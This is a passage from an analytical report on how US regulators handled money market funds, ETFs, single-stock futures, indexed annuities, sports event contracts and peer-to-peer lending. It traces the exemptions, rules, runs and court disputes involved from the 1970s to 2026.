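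Many funds responded by applying for exemptions. The SEC let them carry on temporarily and ordered a hearing. The penny-rounding funds settled with SEC staff before anyone gave evidence. The amortized-cost funds went through hearings from November 1978 to March 1979, then offered to settle before the agency announced a decision. The SEC allowed the $1.00 price on conditions. A fund could buy only high-quality debt maturing within a year, and the average maturity of its portfolio could not exceed 120 days. Its board of directors had a special duty to keep the price stable. If a fund used amortized cost, its board also had to compare the $1.00 price with market values and promptly consider what to do if the gap exceeded half of 1 percent.

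The 1979 settlement became the template for nearly 100 more orders. In July 1983 the SEC turned the template into a general rule, Rule 2a-7, so funds no longer had to apply individually. The SEC (1983) received 21 comment letters, and every writer favored having a rule. In 1991 the SEC tightened the conditions, extended them to every fund that called itself a money market fund, and made the funds state in their advertisements that the government did not guarantee them.

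The SEC negotiated the terms of exemptions with a few applicants, watched the results for about four years, and then based a general rule on what seemed to work. The conditions were all meant to make losses rare or catch them early, and none required anyone to set money aside to cover a loss.

### Why the holders of a safe fund run

Suppose a fund has 100 million shares and its portfolio has fallen to $99.6 million, or $0.996 a share. The gap is within the half-cent tolerance, so the fund still pays $1.00 a share. Holders of 50 million shares leave and collect $50 million. The remaining 50 million shares are now backed by $49.6 million, or $0.992 each, which is outside the tolerance and rounds to 99 cents. This second drop happened without any further investment losses, because the holders who left received $200,000 that belonged to those who stayed.

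Once holders have redeemed a fifth of the shares, the rest are worth exactly $0.995, and any further redemption pushes them below the tolerance. If holders redeem three quarters, the rest are worth $0.984. The loss is larger if the fund has to sell securities in a falling market. A holder who expects others to leave therefore has a reason to leave first, even if the original loss was trivial. Banks face the same problem, but deposit insurance removes most depositors' reason to run, and the bank's shareholders absorb the first losses.

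A money market fund "breaks the buck" when its share price falls below $1.00. Only one small fund did so between 1983 and 2008, but management companies had often stepped in to prevent it, for example by buying a troubled security from their fund at more than its market price. SEC staff counted more than 300 cases since the 1980s in which a company had given such support or sought permission to give it, according to the *Statement of SEC Chairman Mary L. Schapiro on Money Market Fund Reform* (2012). No law required the companies to help, and customers saw only a steady one-dollar price.

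### September 2008

The Reserve Primary Fund, run by the company that had launched the first money market fund, held $785 million of Lehman Brothers debt, a little over 1 percent of its assets. The day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the fund broke the buck when its share price fell to 97 cents. Within days, investors withdrew more than $300 billion from "prime" funds, which lend to companies and banks. Short-term credit markets froze, and companies that had nothing to do with Lehman had trouble paying for their daily operations.

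On September 19 the Treasury announced that it would guarantee money market fund shares, and the Federal Reserve began lending to banks so they could buy assets from the funds. The run stopped. The Treasury collected about $1.2 billion in fees for its guarantee and never paid a claim, and investors in the Reserve Primary Fund eventually got back about 99 cents on the dollar. The serious harm was to borrowers who had relied on the funds for credit, and taxpayers had carried a very large risk. Congress then barred the Treasury from funding such a guarantee the same way again.

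### The fight over reform

By early 2010 money market funds held more than $3.3 trillion, over 30 percent of the assets of all registered investment companies, according to the SEC's *Money Market Fund Reform* (2010). The first round of reform cut the maximum average maturity of their portfolios from 90 days to 60. It also required prime funds to keep at least 10 percent of their assets in forms they could turn into cash within a day, and 30 percent within a week. The industry strongly supported these changes, as its trade association, the ICI, told the Senate in *Perspectives on Money Market Mutual Fund Reforms* (2012), and Schapiro acknowledged that the SEC had drawn them largely from the industry's own report. The changes made the portfolios safer, but investors who expected a run still had a reason to withdraw first.

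Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, wanted to remove that reason. ThinkAdvisor's *Regulators' fight to reform money market funds continues* (2012) describes the two options in her 2012 plan. Funds could either let their share price float with the market, as other mutual funds do, or keep the $1.00 price if they held significant capital against losses and held back part of departing investors' money. The second option was much closer to banking regulation. InvestmentNews reported that the chief executive of Federated Investors, a large manager of money market funds, told a Senate hearing that every one of her ideas would destroy the industry and called them "medicine that is deadly to the healthy".

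In August 2012 three of the five commissioners refused to support the plan, so the SEC could not publish it for comment. Two of them, Troy Paredes and Daniel Gallagher, argued in a joint statement that the data and analysis did not support Schapiro's changes (reproduced on Jim Hamilton's blog as *Commissioners Paredes and Gallagher Issue Joint Statement on Money Fund Reform*, 2012). The third, Luis Aguilar, was a Democrat, so the commissioners did not split along party lines. A council of federal financial regulators that Dodd-Frank had created then put pressure on the SEC to act by publishing its own reform proposals.

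The SEC adopted a compromise in July 2014 by three votes to two, and it took effect in October 2016. Prime and tax-exempt funds for institutions had to let their prices float, calculated to a hundredth of a cent. In the earlier example, the people who left would have received $0.9960 a share, and the people who stayed would have lost nothing. Funds for individuals and funds that hold government debt kept the $1.00 price. The SEC also let the boards of prime and tax-exempt funds charge departing investors a fee of up to 2 percent, or stop withdrawals for up to ten business days (a "gate"), if assets convertible to cash within a week fell below 30 percent of the fund's total. Each fund had to publish that percentage daily.

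Economists in the Federal Reserve system had already described how a fund's power to block withdrawals could cause the runs it was meant to stop. In the model in *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs* (Cipriani, Martin and colleagues, 2014), some investors learn that a fund's assets have become riskier before they know whether the fund will lose money. If they can always withdraw later, they do better to wait, because the investment may turn out well. If the fund can block withdrawals once the news is bad, they do better to leave at once. Kara Stein, one of the two commissioners who voted against the rule, made the same objection.

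The industry dismissed the worry that gates would cause runs in ICI's *"Preemptive Runs" and Money Market Fund Gates and Fees*. It pointed out that some hedge funds and European mutual funds already had gates and had not suffered runs because of them, and argued that a fund with a floating price would rarely need a gate. Neither reply dealt with investors who feared a gate that the fund never intended to use.

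### March 2020

As Covid-19 spread in March 2020, companies and investors wanted cash. Figures in the SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023) show that how much they withdrew depended on the kind of fund.

| Type of fund | Flow of money | Period in March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime, for institutions, open to the public | About $100 billion out (30 percent) | 11 to 24 |
| Prime, for institutions, not open to the public | $17 billion out (6 percent) | 9 to 20 |
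| Prime, for individuals | $48 billion out (11 percent) | Last three weeks |
| Tax-exempt | $12 billion out (8 percent) | 12 to 25 |
| Government | $838 billion in | Whole month |

No fund charged a fee or closed a gate, but the threat of them seems to have made the run worse. In *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found that investors left faster as a fund's published percentage fell toward 30. Three tests suggest that investors were reacting to the gates, and not to a shortage of cash alone. Assets convertible to cash within one day, which matter more in a panic but had no link to gates, did not predict withdrawals. Withdrawals in 2008, before gates existed, did not speed up near 30 percent. And the pattern held when the economists looked only at changes in liquidity from securities maturing on dates fixed before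 the crisis, which withdrawals could not have caused.

The 30 percent was meant as a reserve for paying investors who wanted to leave, but falling below it might frighten everyone else. Managers therefore also had a reason to preserve the reserve and sell longer-term debt into a market that had almost stopped trading. BlackRock, a large fund manager, called the percentage an "amber flashing light" for investors.

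Gates were not the only cause of the 2020 run. Prime funds had similar withdrawals in 2008 without them, and some funds with plenty of cash also had large withdrawals in 2020. Many fund managers argued that the whole short-term debt market had seized up and that money market funds were not a significant cause. There is strong evidence that the threshold accelerated the run, but it does not show that the run would have been avoided without the threshold. The floating price did not prevent a run, although Li and colleagues found no sign that it made withdrawals worse.

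The Federal Reserve announced another rescue on March 18, in which it lent banks money to buy securities from the funds. The loans peaked at just over $50 billion. Withdrawals slowed, and American funds recovered faster than similar offshore funds that could not use the program.

In July 2023 the SEC abolished the gates, again by three votes to two. It raised the share of assets that funds must be able to convert to cash within a day to 25 percent, and within a week to 50 percent. Institutional prime and tax-exempt funds must now charge a fee when a day's net withdrawals exceed 5 percent of their assets, so that departing investors pay the cost of selling securities to repay them. The ICI supported cutting the link between the threshold and the gates. It told the SEC that the possibility of a gate had made investors withdraw heavily in 2020, which was close to the outcome the ICI had dismissed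 in 2014.

The SEC had first proposed "swing pricing", which would have adjusted a fund's share price for these selling costs. It dropped the idea after many fund managers objected that it would be hard to operate and might not prevent runs. It also declined to require capital.

By March 2023, government funds held $4.4 trillion of the industry's $5.7 trillion. Institutional prime funds open to the public, which suffered the worst run in 2020, held about 5 percent of its assets. Several managers closed or converted such funds before the mandatory fee took effect in 2024. The industry kept growing and passed $7 trillion in 2025.

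### How an exchange-traded fund works

An ETF also pools money and buys securities, but investors trade its shares on a stock exchange throughout the day at market prices. They cannot sell individual shares back to the fund. Only certain large trading firms, called authorized participants, deal with the fund directly, and only in big blocks of shares called creation units.

Authorized participants keep the market price close to the value of the fund's holdings. Suppose each share has $50.00 of securities behind it but trades at $49.80. An authorized participant buys 50,000 shares for $2,490,000 and exchanges them with the fund for a basket of securities worth $2,500,000. The firm makes $10,000 before costs, and its buying pushes the share price back up. If the shares trade above $50.00, the firm buys the securities, exchanges them for new shares and sells the shares.

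The 1940 Act did not provide for such a fund. Its rules were written for funds whose redeemable shares any holder could return to the fund, and whose investors bought and sold at the value of the fund's holdings. In 1992 the SEC approved the first American ETF, which tracked the S&P 500 index of large companies. It justified the exemption by pointing to the close tie between the share price and the value of the holdings.

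### Three hundred orders and one rule

Over the next 27 years the SEC issued more than 300 exemptive orders for ETFs, according to its *Exchange-Traded Funds* (2019). Before 2000, a company with an order for one ETF needed another order, or an amendment, to launch the next. Later orders also covered the company's future ETFs. In 2008 the agency first approved an ETF whose managers picked investments instead of following an index.

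The SEC changed the terms of its orders as it learned, so rival companies operated under different rules, depending partly on when they had applied and who their lawyers were. Many older orders gave a company considerable freedom in choosing which securities to exchange with authorized participants. Later orders generally required a basket that mirrored the whole portfolio, which could make trading more expensive. According to the law firm Stradley Ronon (2019), ETFs that followed an index made by an affiliated company had to publish their holdings every day, but ETFs that followed an outside company's index did not.

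The SEC proposed a general rule for ETFs in March 2008 but did not adopt one until September 2019, when it had 2,000 ETFs to learn from. Rule 6c-11 lets most ETFs start without an individual order if they publish their holdings every business day, report how far their price has differed from the value of those holdings, and keep written policies for custom baskets. The conditions are the same for actively managed and index ETFs, because a decade of trading had shown that the prices of both stayed close to the value of their holdings. A year later, the SEC canceled most of the old orders, so the funds relying on them had to move to the common rule. The SEC expected this to lower barriers to entry.

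ETFs held about $3.3 trillion when the SEC adopted the rule and more than $12 trillion by 2025. On August 24, 2015, after a chaotic market opening, many ETFs briefly traded far below the value of their holdings. Bond ETFs did so again in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve later bought more than $8 billion of ETF shares to support the corporate bond market. But investors who sold at a discount bore the cost of leaving themselves, rather than passing it on to those who stayed.

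### Leveraged funds and other hard cases

A leveraged ETF promises a multiple of an index's return each day, and an inverse ETF promises the opposite of that return. Over longer periods, their returns can differ from what investors expect. Suppose an index starts at 100, rises 10 percent to 110 and then falls 10 percent to 99, a loss of 1 percent. A fund that doubles each day's return goes from 100 to 120 and then to 96, a loss of 4 percent. An investor who expected to lose 2 percent has lost twice as much, although the fund doubled the index's return each day as promised.

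After 2009, SEC staff stopped supporting new exemptions for leveraged and inverse ETFs, but companies that already had exemptions could keep using them. The freeze was meant to protect investors, but it also protected those few companies from competition. At the end of 2018 there were 167 leveraged and inverse ETFs with about $30 billion in assets, or 1 percent of the ETF market. The SEC initially excluded them from Rule 6c-11. In 2020 it adopted a general rule on funds' use of derivatives and opened Rule 6c-11 to ETFs that offer up to twice an index's return. Existing funds that offered three times the return could continue, but companies could not launch new ones.

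Companies still apply for individual exemptions when a product does not fit the general rules. In February 2026 F/m Investments obtained an exemption and became the first firm since Vanguard to offer one fund through both ETF shares and ordinary mutual fund shares, according to Seward & Kissel (2026). The same month the SEC exempted a WisdomTree money market fund so that investors can trade its $1.00 shares throughout the day. Investors can pay with stablecoins, which are crypto tokens meant to stay worth a dollar and can suffer runs much like those on money market funds.

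### Why the outcomes differed

The two exemptions freed funds from different duties. ETFs did not have to redeem individual shares, but their prices still moved when their holdings did. Money market funds did not have to reflect small losses in their share price, a requirement that normally stops people who leave a mutual fund from passing their losses to people who stay.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, and three Harvard finance professors offered a broader explanation in their letters to the SEC on the 2023 rules. They described money market funds as hybrids of a security and a bank product that investors treat like cash. On this view, the mistake was putting the funds in the wrong legal category. Banks that promise a dollar on demand have capital requirements, deposit insurance, examiners and access to central bank loans. The SEC cannot insure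 savings or lend to a fund in a panic, so it could not give the funds the same protections.

This is mostly right, but it understates the SEC's responsibility. The SEC had the power to impose capital requirements under the same Act, as Schapiro's 2012 plan would have done, but the plan lacked the votes. Bank regulation doesn't always prevent runs either. In March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day from Silicon Valley Bank, where most deposits were above the insurance limit. Government money market funds operate under the same rule with the same $1.00 price, yet investors moved large sums into them in 2020. The danger came from combining a fixed price with company and bank debt that was hard to sell in a crisis. Bank-like rules for prime funds alone would have addressed this danger, and most of the industry could have continued unchanged.

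The industry's size clearly helped it resist such rules, as Robertson argues. But the SEC had tried to stop the $1.00 price in the 1970s, when the industry was tiny, and still settled. Small savers were getting a much better return than banks could legally pay them, and a ban would have taken that return away to prevent a loss that had not yet happened. That benefit counts in the exemption's favor. The SEC also changed the rule in 1991, 2010, 2014 and 2023 without needing a new statute.

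The SEC could learn much more from its ETF exemptions than from its money market fund exemptions. An ETF's discount or premium is visible every trading day, so the agency could see whether the mechanism worked and which conditions it could drop. A money market fund's price stayed at $1.00 even on nearly all bad days, and when a portfolio lost value, the management company usually covered the loss. Twenty-five quiet years under Rule 2a-7 therefore gave the SEC little evidence about how investors would behave if a large fund failed and nobody covered the loss.

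## Single-stock futures, indexed annuities and event contracts: products two regulators claimed

The SEC regulated money market funds and ETFs largely on its own. Other products fit two legal definitions at once, so two regulators had a claim to them. Congress put futures on the shares of a single company under the SEC and the CFTC jointly in 2000, and few Americans ever traded them. Indexed annuities are insurance contracts whose interest depends on a stock index. Congress left them to state insurance regulators in 2010, and annual sales have roughly quadrupled since then. Event contracts pay out if something happens, such as a team winning a game. Congress has not clearly said who should supervise contracts on sports, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether state gambling laws apply to them.

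### The 1982 accord and the square hole

A single-stock future usually covers 100 shares in one company. The CFTC had jurisdiction over it as a future, but its price follows the share price almost exactly, and the SEC polices trading in shares.

In 1981 the two agencies were already disputing jurisdiction over another hybrid, options on government-backed mortgage securities. That December their chairmen, John Shad of the SEC and Philip Johnson of the CFTC, agreed on how to divide jurisdiction, and Congress wrote the agreement into law over the next thirteen months. The SEC got options on securities, and the CFTC got futures on broad stock indexes. The chairmen could not agree on futures on individual company shares, so Congress imposed a ban that was meant to be temporary but lasted 18 years. The SEC feared that traders would use these futures to get around its insider trading rules and the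 federal limits on borrowing to buy shares.

The accord divided the products that existed in 1981 between the two regulators, but exchanges soon created a new one. In 1989 the SEC allowed three stock exchanges to trade "index participations". The buyer paid the full value of a basket of stocks up front, received payments that matched the dividends, and could hold the contract indefinitely, much like a share in a fund. But no fund owned the stocks. Instead, the seller promised to pay the value of the index when the buyer cashed out, much like the seller of a future.

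The Chicago futures exchanges sued, and in *Chicago Mercantile Exchange v. SEC* (1989) a federal appeals court ruled for them. Judge Frank Easterbrook, who compared the task to deciding whether tetrahedrons belong in square or round holes, concluded that index participations had features of both securities and futures. The statute gave the CFTC sole authority over anything that was both a security and a future on a stock index. The SEC therefore had no power to approve index participations, regardless of whether they were useful or dangerous, and trading stopped.

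Investors still wanted to trade a whole index like a share. The American Stock Exchange, one of the three exchanges, went on to develop the first American ETF, which began trading in 1993. The fund owned the stocks in its index, which put it under the SEC and arguably made it a better product. But the exchange had designed it around the boundary between two agencies' jurisdictions, and investors waited more than three years for it.

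### Two regulators at once

In the 2000 Act Congress lifted the ban and created a new category, the "security future", which counted as both a security and a future. An exchange or broker registered with one agency could register with the other by filing a short notice, and the two agencies had to agree on margin, the deposit a trader keeps against possible losses. Public trading could have started in December 2001, but the agencies did not finish the margin rule until August 2002. Two new exchanges opened that November. NQLX, a venture of Nasdaq and a London futures exchange, stopped trading in 2004. OneChicago, which the three big Chicago derivatives exchanges had set up together, closed in September 2020.

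The market for single-stock futures was always tiny. In 2007, one of its better years, OneChicago traded about 8 million contracts, while American options exchanges traded almost 2.9 billion.

The margin rule did much to discourage trading in single-stock futures. Congress worried that traders would abandon options if futures needed smaller deposits, so it required margin on security futures to be at least as high as on comparable options. The agencies set it at 20 percent of the contract's value, or $1,000 for 100 shares at $50 each. For a similar deposit, a trader could already buy a call option and sell a put option at the same strike price, which together gain and lose almost exactly as the future does. Futures on broad stock indexes often needed only about 5 percent. The rule prevented regulatory arbitrage between futures and options, but it also removed one of the main reasons to trade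 the futures.

From 2007, large options customers could post margin based on the overall risk of their portfolios, which meant about 15 percent for an unhedged position in one stock. OneChicago petitioned the agencies in 2008 to lower the margin on its futures to match. They agreed in October 2020, a month after OneChicago had closed.

The two agencies took twelve years to change one number, which is a strong argument against joint supervision, since either could hold up the other. But joint supervision probably explains only part of the failure. American traders already had a deep options market that did the same job. Brokers earned interest on loans to customers who bought shares with borrowed money, and futures would have cut into that income. Stock futures also stayed small in Hong Kong, which had no split between a securities and a futures regulator. They succeeded in India, where they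 replaced a popular way of carrying share trades forward on credit that the regulator had just banned. With one regulator and lower margins, OneChicago might have had a modest business instead of a negligible one. The market also never grew large enough for anything serious to go wrong, so it provides little evidence about the quality of joint supervision.

### How an indexed annuity pays

Insurers began selling indexed annuities in the mid-1990s. Suppose a buyer pays $100,000 for one that follows the S&P 500, with gains capped at 6 percent a year. If the index rises 4 percent in a year, the insurer credits $4,000. If it rises 15 percent, the credit is $6,000. If it falls 20 percent, the insurer credits nothing and the balance stays the same. The calculation generally ignores dividends.

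The insurer can meet these terms without predicting the stock market. If bonds yield 5 percent, it can put about $95,000 into bonds that will be worth $100,000 at the end of the year. It spends part of the remainder on options that pay for any rise in the index up to 6 percent and keeps the rest for costs and profit.

Most of what the teacher pays is hard to see. A lower cap on returns works like a fee but never appears on a bill. Withdrawing a large sum early triggers a surrender charge, which can start at 10 percent or more and take ten years to disappear. The insurer often pays the agent a commission of around 6 or 7 percent and recovers it through lower caps and surrender charges.

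The Securities Act exempts annuity contracts that state insurance regulators supervise. In 1959 the Supreme Court held that the exemption did not cover variable annuities, whose value rises and falls with an investment portfolio, because the buyer bears the investment risk. Indexed annuities fall in between, because the insurer bears the risk of a market crash but the buyer still risks earning very little for ten years on money that is expensive to withdraw.

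### Rule 151A and the exclusion

In December 2008 the SEC voted four to one to bring indexed annuities under securities law. Its Rule 151A denied the securities-law exemption for annuities to an indexed annuity if the insurer was more likely than not to pay more than the guaranteed minimum. Since insurers designed these products to pay more than the minimum, the rule would have covered nearly all new ones. Insurers would have had to register them and give buyers a prospectus, and agents would have needed a securities license as well as an insurance license.

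Insurers thought the test was backwards, because securities law is usually meant to protect buyers from getting less than they expected, and this test depended on their getting more. The SEC answered that the buyer had paid for an uncertain return that depended on the stock market, and that disclosure is supposed to help with that kind of decision. The SEC had the better argument about the purpose of disclosure, but the test was an odd way to express it.

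In *American Equity Investment Life Insurance Co. v. SEC*, the federal appeals court in Washington accepted in 2009 that the SEC had read the word "annuity" reasonably. But the SEC also had to consider the rule's effects on efficiency, competition and capital formation, and the court found that it had not properly examined how much protection state law already gave buyers. It therefore could not show what federal rules would add. The court struck down the rule in July 2010. Nine days later President Obama signed Dodd-Frank, in which Congress told the SEC to treat most such annuities as exempt.

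This exclusion was much more careful than the one Congress had given swaps ten years earlier. State insurance regulators already licensed the sellers, approved the contracts and set the reserves that insurers had to hold. Congress also gave up federal supervision only on two conditions. The annuity had to meet state laws that guarantee a minimum value to people who withdraw early. For contracts sold from mid-2013, either the relevant state had to adopt the 2010 model rule from the state regulators' national association, which requires sellers to check that an annuity suits the buyer, or the insurer had to follow equivalent practices nationwide.

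Sales of indexed annuities rose from about $32 billion in 2010 to more than $120 billion in 2024, according to LIMRA, an insurance industry research group. The category has had no federal rescue, and stock market falls have not reduced holders' balances. The more serious danger is that an insurer fails, which Rule 151A would not have prevented. That risk may have grown, since private equity firms now own several large annuity sellers and invest more of the premiums in private loans. Insurance regulators, not the SEC, are responsible for supervising those investments.

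The evidence on sales practices is less reassuring, although most of it is old or indirect. In 2007 Minnesota's attorney general reached a settlement with Allianz Life that let thousands of older buyers ask for their money back. In 2015 Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff found that 13 of 15 annuity companies offered agents trips or other rewards for sales. The industry cites the low number of complaints to state regulators, but someone who earns 3 percent a year when a Treasury bond would have paid 4 percent may never realize there is anything to complain about. The SEC could have required a plain table of caps, charges and past returns, which would plausibly have helped some buyers. The state regulators strengthened their model rule in 2020 to make agents act in the buyer's best interest and say how they are paid, and almost every state has adopted the new version.

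Insurers accept that a close relative of the indexed annuity, the registered index-linked annuity, is a security. It offers higher caps on gains, but the buyer can lose money. With a 10 percent "buffer", the insurer absorbs the first 10 percent of any fall, so if the index drops 25 percent, a $100,000 balance falls to $85,000. For years insurers had to register these annuities on forms meant for companies selling stocks and bonds, which required details of little use to annuity buyers, such as executive pay. In December 2022 Congress ordered the SEC to write a suitable form. The SEC tested drafts on investors and in July 2024 adapted its variable annuity form to cover these products, so the prospectus now starts with a summary of the possible losses and charges.

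Sales of these annuities had reached about $47 billion a year before the new form existed, so the old forms were more a nuisance than a barrier. The case suggests that an existing category can work well for a new product once somebody removes the duties that make no sense for it. The border between the two kinds of annuity is also fairly sensible, because an insurer can move its product out of the SEC's reach only by taking on the risk of market losses itself, which benefits the buyer.

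### How a bet on a game became a swap

An event contract usually pays $1 if something happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract on the home team winning trades at 60 cents, traders collectively think the team has about a 60 percent chance. Exchanges registered with the CFTC have listed event contracts since the 1990s, at first on subjects such as insured storm losses, bankruptcies and the weather. They added about five new contracts a year until 2020 and about 1,600 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). Sports reportedly account for more than 85 percent of trading on Kalshi, a leading event-contract exchange.

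Kalshi argues that state gambling law does not apply to its contracts because they are swaps, and the CFTC has exclusive jurisdiction over swaps that trade on its registered exchanges. The argument relies on the 2010 definition of a swap, which has broad wording about events that have economic consequences. For example, a contract on Sunday's game pays $1 if the home team wins, and a win can affect the revenue of bars, hotels and shirt sellers.

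The 2000 Act made these contracts easy to launch. Before then, an exchange needed the CFTC's approval for each new contract and had to show that trading in it would not be contrary to the public interest. The CFTC read this as requiring that people use the contract for hedging or pricing more than occasionally. The Act abolished the requirement, and an exchange can now certify that a contract complies with the law and start trading.

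Congress foresaw bets on games. Dodd-Frank lets the CFTC ban an event contract that involves gaming, war, terrorism, assassination or activity illegal under state or federal law if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who managed the derivatives part of the bill, gave contracts on the Super Bowl as an example of what she wanted to stop. In 2011 the CFTC adopted Rule 40.11, the text of which bans all contracts in these groups. According to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, the CFTC explained that Congress had meant to "prevent gambling through the futures markets". So the law had both a wide definition and a ban, and sports betting on federal exchanges became possible when the CFTC stopped applying the ban.

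### How the CFTC changed its mind

The ban still worked in 2020, when an exchange proposed contracts on National Football League games. CFTC staff drafted an order against the contracts, and the exchange withdrew the proposal before a vote.

A 2024 ruling on election contracts weakened the CFTC's position. The agency had barred Kalshi from offering contracts on which party would control Congress, arguing that staking money on an election is itself gaming. Kalshi replied that a contract "involves" gaming only if the underlying event is a game. A federal judge agreed, and since elections are not games, Kalshi won. The same reading should have left sports contracts exposed to a ban, because a football game is plainly a game.

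By then exchanges were preparing to sell them. In January 2025 the CFTC opened a review of contracts on which team would win championships and which town would host the celebration. It asked the exchange to suspend trading during the review. The exchange refused, and the CFTC never ruled on the contracts. Under new leadership, the agency dropped its appeal in the election case that year, and in 2026 it began suing states that tried to apply their gambling laws.

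The CFTC's explanations have shifted too. One of its lawyers told a federal appeals court that sports contracts did not involve gaming, which the agency then took to mean casino-type games, according to InGame, a gambling news site. In June 2026 the agency proposed a definition of gaming that covers sports, but also proposed to treat most sports contracts as consistent with the public interest. It reasoned that their prices could give hotels and restaurants useful information, and that leagues have their own integrity rules. It said some contracts were likely to fail the public interest test, including those on player injuries, referees' decisions, single plays, fights and games below college level.

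On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a final version of the rule, which Gayed (2026) describes in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*. The agency first asks whether a contract pays out on a listed activity such as gaming. If it does, the agency decides whether that particular contract is against the public interest. The final version drops the automatic ban in the 2011 text and takes effect 60 days after publication.

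The information argument is reasonable for weather or elections but weak for most games. A hotel near a stadium can look up a bookmaker's odds, so it gains little from a second set of prices. The stronger argument for a federal market is that customers trade with each other at competitive prices, while a bookmaker sets odds in its own favor and can turn away people who win. This advantage supports creating better betting markets, but it doesn't support classifying bets as derivatives.

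### Duties that did not fit

The swap rules suit these contracts badly. The post-crisis reporting duties, for example, were meant for large private contracts between institutions, not for millions of one-dollar positions. In May 2026 CFTC staff promised not to enforce these duties against event-contract exchanges, according to The Block's *CFTC issues blanket no-action letter on prediction markets* (2026). In November the agency replaced them with futures-style reporting, which starts on January 29, 2027, and requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026).

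The swap definition was also too broad. Ordinary people may trade swaps only on a registered exchange, so if a bet on Sunday's game is a swap, the same bet at a licensed casino is an illegal off-exchange swap. States argued from this that Congress could not have meant the definition to cover sports. In October 2026 the CFTC responded with a rule that excludes licensed sportsbooks from the swap definition, and proposed another that would explicitly include event contracts (Tupikova, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*, 2026). Under the two rules, the same bet would be a gambling product at a casino and a federal derivative on an exchange.

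Some event contracts might belong to the SEC, because a contract on a single company's results looks rather like a security-based swap. The SEC and the CFTC have asked for comments on where such contracts fall, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection With the Special Rule*. CME Group, the largest American futures exchange operator, which also offers event contracts, told the CFTC that thousands of listed contracts may not be swaps.

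The CFTC is in effect building a new category inside an old one. It claims jurisdiction over event contracts by classifying them as swaps, then replaces the duties that come with that classification. This is faster than waiting for Congress, but the new rules depend on courts accepting that a bet on a game is a swap.

The CFTC did not propose these customer protections until December 3, 2026, almost two years after sports contracts spread nationwide. The proposal would limit advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" trading offers and funding accounts by credit card. By December 2025, sports contracts had about $6 billion in monthly volume and 1.55 million customer accounts, according to figures Gayed takes from the text of the final rule. State-licensed bookmakers pay gambling taxes and generally have to contribute to or offer programs for problem gamblers. The exchanges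 avoided those duties in the meantime, so their growth is weak evidence that customers were better off.

### Four appeals courts

State regulators ordered Kalshi and its rivals to stop, and the exchanges sued to block the orders or fought the states' own suits. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Litigation Tracker* counted 146 lawsuits by late November 2026. Four federal appeals courts had ruled by then.

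| Court | State | Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit | New Jersey | April 6 | For Kalshi, 2 to 1 |
| Ninth Circuit | Nevada | August 28 | Against Kalshi, 3 to 0 |
| Sixth Circuit | Ohio and Tennessee | September 25 | Against Kalshi |
| Fourth Circuit | Maryland | November 18 | Against Kalshi, 2 to 1 |

The Fourth Circuit upheld a lower court's refusal to block Maryland from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi while the case continues, so it did not finally decide the merits.

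The courts have to decide whether a sports contract is a swap and, if it is, whether federal law displaces state gambling law. Kalshi has a good case on the wording alone, since the definition of a swap is very broad and Congress gave the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction". It can also argue that Congress would not have let the CFTC ban contracts that involve gaming unless such contracts could come under the CFTC's authority.

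The states mostly argue from context. In 2010 a federal statute barred most states from legalizing sports betting, and the Supreme Court struck it down only in 2018. It would have been strange for Congress to permit sports betting nationwide through a definition in a bill about the financial crisis, without mentioning it. Congress also listed a contract's illegality under state law as a reason to ban it, which suggests that it expected state law to keep applying. A federal judge in Nevada added a textual argument in 2025, that the "event" is the game and the winner is only its outcome. This distinction is weak, because a team's victory can easily be described as an event too.

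The states seem to have the better case on sports. A reading of "swap" that makes every casino bet illegal is probably wrong, and the CFTC's October rule avoids that result without explaining why Congress would have written a definition that produced it. In the annuity case, the court deferred to the SEC's reasonable reading of an unclear term, but the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so judges must now decide what "swap" means themselves rather than defer to the CFTC.

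Federal and state officials are working against each other. In late October the CFTC sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. Within days Utah's prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies. Kalshi stopped opening new contracts for Utah customers in November, and the state then asked a court to dismiss the charges, while keeping the right to file them again. Some actions cover more than sports, such as a temporary order Louisiana obtained in November that also covered contracts on elections and awards.

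New Jersey, the brokerage Robinhood and Crypto.com's exchange asked the Supreme Court in September to settle the question. Ohio led 38 other states and the District of Columbia in urging it to hear New Jersey's case, and the National Football League also urged it to do so, according to Tupikova's *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (2026). The law professor Steve Vladeck thinks the justices will have to take up the issue, perhaps during their current term (*262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, 2026). As of early December they had not agreed to hear any of the cases.

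If the Court sides with the states, the exchanges will have to get licenses or block customers state by state, and an industry with more than a million customers will ask Congress for help. If it sides with Kalshi, federal law will displace state gambling rules for these contracts, much as it did for swaps in 2000. Unlike with swaps, the CFTC would still have the power to supervise the contracts, but it has only just begun to write the rules.

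## Peer-to-peer loans: American securities law and a new British category

Peer-to-peer loans allow a rough comparison of two legal approaches, which American sports contracts do not. The SEC classified the loans as securities in 2008, while the United Kingdom created a new category for them that took effect in 2014. Britain ended up with many more platforms and far easier access for ordinary lenders, but also several failures that cost those lenders money. By 2022 most of the largest platforms in both countries had stopped taking money from the public.

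### How a peer-to-peer loan works

A peer-to-peer platform is a website where people lend money to strangers. Suppose Maria wants to borrow $10,000 for three years to pay off her credit cards. The platform checks her credit record, gives her a grade, sets an interest rate of 12 percent and lists the loan without her name. Four hundred people put in $25 each. Maria makes monthly payments to the platform, which keeps a fee of about 1 percent and divides the rest among the lenders.

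On the main American platforms, a Utah bank called WebBank makes the loan and immediately sells it to the platform for the amount the lenders have put up. *Person-To-Person Lending* (2011), a study by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the platforms used WebBank so they could offer the same terms nationwide. States cap interest rates at different levels, but a bank can charge borrowers in other states the rates its home state allows.

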